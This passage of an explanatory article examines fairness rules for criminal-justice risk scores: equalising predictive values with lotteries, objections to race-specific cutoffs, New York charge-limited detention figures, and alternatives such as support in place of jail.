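For Broward, Benger and Ligett assumed that each decile's pooled reoffence rate held for both black and white defendants. Labelling everyone with a rate of at least 50 percent, which in the published data means a score of 6 or more, gave these results:

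| | One cutoff | Equal PPV and FOR |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, black / white | 68.1% / 66.1% | 64.5% / 64.5% |
| FOR, black / white | 36.2% / 32.7% | 33.5% / 33.5% |
| Correct labels | 66.3% | 65.6% |

The most accurate rule that gives black and white defendants equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal false omission rates (FOR) labels every black defendant who scores 5 or more high-risk. No cutoff alone achieves this for white defendants, though 6 comes closest, so the rule for them is partly random. Benger and Ligett's general method combines a cutoff with a lottery that ignores the score. Other combinations can give the same PPV and FOR, so an agency could probably limit the lottery to scores near the cutoff.

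Equalising the PPV and FOR adds only about seven errors per 1,000 defendants, but it lowers the cutoff for black defendants, which gives them more false positives. Equalising error rates would require the opposite change. Benger and Ligett also looked for the rule that comes closest to equal error rates while keeping the PPV and FOR equal. That rule gives both groups the PPV and FOR that black defendants had under the single cutoff, so it keeps black defendants' labels the same and labels fewer white defendants high risk. Both rules widen the gap between the shares of black and white defendants labelled high risk. An agency that adopted either rule to answer ProPublica's complaint would worsen the disparity that ProPublica reported.

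The extra reoffenders in the published file also affect this result, so corrected rates would probably change which rule is most accurate. With more than two groups, there may be no combination of PPV and FOR that all of them can reach.

### Objections to separate cutoffs and lotteries

Under a race-specific cutoff, a court could release a black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. American courts apply strict scrutiny when a government treats people differently by race, so the policy must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific cutoffs to face this test. Such cutoffs would be even harder to defend now, because in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Reich and Vijaykumar's method has one cutoff but uses race to construct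 the scores, so it would probably face the same challenge.

*Beyond the Algorithm*, a Center for Court Innovation report by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, adds that separate cutoffs would be difficult in practice because a court would have to decide each defendant's race before it knew which cutoff to apply. The report concludes that race-specific models would be worse than the problem they were meant to solve.

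The moral objection to separate cutoffs is that people with the same risk deserve the same treatment. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) discusses the reply that different cutoffs may be justified if the data are biased against one group. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a black defendant may have a lower risk of offending than a white defendant with the same score, and a single cutoff would then hold black defendants to a stricter standard.

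Mayson answers in *Bias In, Bias Out* that this correction requires knowing how often each group really offends, which is generally unknown. Adjusting the predictions until they look equal would make them reflect "neither the data nor any demonstrable reality". Equalising error rates would not correct for uneven policing either, because the adjustment uses the groups' scores and recorded arrests, not the number of offences the police missed.

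Separate cutoffs are easier to defend when they label people in every group at the same probability of reoffending. Women in Broward reoffended less often than men with the same decile, so a higher decile cutoff for women would label both sexes at roughly the same risk. This adjusts for the difference in what a decile means for each sex, whereas choosing cutoffs to equalise error rates means deliberately labelling groups at different levels of risk.

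Wu and colleagues also suggest allowing small differences between groups, for example up to 5 percent. This reduces the loss of accuracy, but people with the same score can still receive different labels because of their race.

Another objection to lotteries is that two people of the same race with the same score can receive different labels, and the court can give neither of them a reason. One reply is that any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since people at deciles 4 and 5 in Broward reoffended at similar rates. A lottery also seems fair when a treatment programme has too few places for people with equally strong claims. But random changes to labels could also lead to jailing someone whom the agency itself considers low risk, and neither reply justifies that.

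An agency can sometimes avoid the lottery by using a finer scale. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that when risk scores vary continuously, plain cutoffs can equalise either detention rates or false positive rates. With only ten deciles, an exact match usually requires splitting the people at one score by lottery. Using raw scores would reduce the need for this, but the cutoffs would still differ by race.

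### Limiting the label to certain charges

Picard and colleagues tested rules that do not use race, using records of more than 175,000 black, Hispanic and white people arrested in New York City in 2015. They built a research tool from nine facts about each person's record, charge, age and sex. It predicted any new arrest within two years, with an AUC of 0.745, and sorted people into five risk levels. The table gives the share of each group that a court would detain under each rule.

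| Who is detained | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bail decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Top two risk levels | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Highest risk level only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Violent felony or domestic violence charge | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Such a charge and the top two risk levels | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Restricting detention to the highest risk level cuts the false positive rate from 23 to 10 percent for black defendants and from 10 to 3 percent for white defendants. As in Broward, the higher cutoff narrows the percentage-point gap between the two groups' rates but increases their ratio.

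Picard and colleagues favour the last rule in the table, which they say would halve detention and almost eliminate racial disparities. But the figures for this rule don't fit the others. The paper reports a false positive rate of 14 percent for white defendants, yet the rate is only 10 percent when the court detains everyone in the top two risk levels, which includes everyone this rule would detain. The detention rates are doubtful too. Only 15 percent of white defendants faced a qualifying charge, so detaining 13 percent would mean that almost nine in ten of those facing such a charge were in the top two levels, compared with 18 percent of white defendants overall. So large a difference is hard to believe, because the tool gives no points for a violent charge.

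If charge and risk level were unrelated, the rule would detain about 8 percent of black, 6 percent of Hispanic and 3 percent of white defendants. Under that assumption, 3.4 percent of all defendants would have both a qualifying charge and the highest risk level, close to the 3.1 percent that Picard and colleagues report. Limiting detention by charge would therefore probably reduce detention by far more than half, but black defendants might still be more than twice as likely as white defendants to be detained.

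Another weakness of the rule is that the tool predicts arrest for any offence, so a court could detain someone accused of assault because he is likely to be arrested for shoplifting. A better version would combine the charge with a prediction of violence, though such predictions have a low PPV.

### Changing what follows from the label

The harm from unequal false positive rates depends on what the label leads to. If the label led to a 30-day jail term, the gap in Broward would mean an average of 6.4 extra days in jail for black defendants who do not reoffend. The same gap would mean only about 26 extra minutes a month for them if the label led to two hours of monthly meetings.

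Mayson argues that officials should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. This could reduce the harm that unequal predictions do now and, over time, some of the conditions that make people likely to offend. Compulsory support is harder to distinguish from restraint, because someone who misses an appointment may end up in jail.

There is some evidence that agencies can use risk scores to reduce restraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Philadelphia in which using a risk tool reduced the burden of supervision without a significant increase in reoffending. In Virginia, researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average than people released elsewhere. Neither result shows that support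 would work for the people with the highest scores.

A cheaper intervention that works equally well has a lower break-even risk, so an agency that replaces jail with help should reconsider its old definition of high risk.

### Improving the predictions

Better predictions can reduce errors in both groups without holding them to different standards. Reich and Vijaykumar, for example, used a survey with more than 1,800 facts about people's finances and backgrounds to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and bills. When the model left out sensitive facts, a lender's rule approved 60 percent of reliable payers with more education and 52 percent of those with less. When the model used all the facts and the rule had to treat reliable payers in both groups equally, it approved 73 percent of each, and the lender's losses fell.

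The same gain may be harder to achieve in criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model was slightly more accurate than COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it. But with a single cutoff, its false positive rates for black and white defendants still differed by 18 percentage points. To close that gap, new information would have to distinguish much better between people who will and will not reoffend. More arrest records could add more of the effects of uneven policing.
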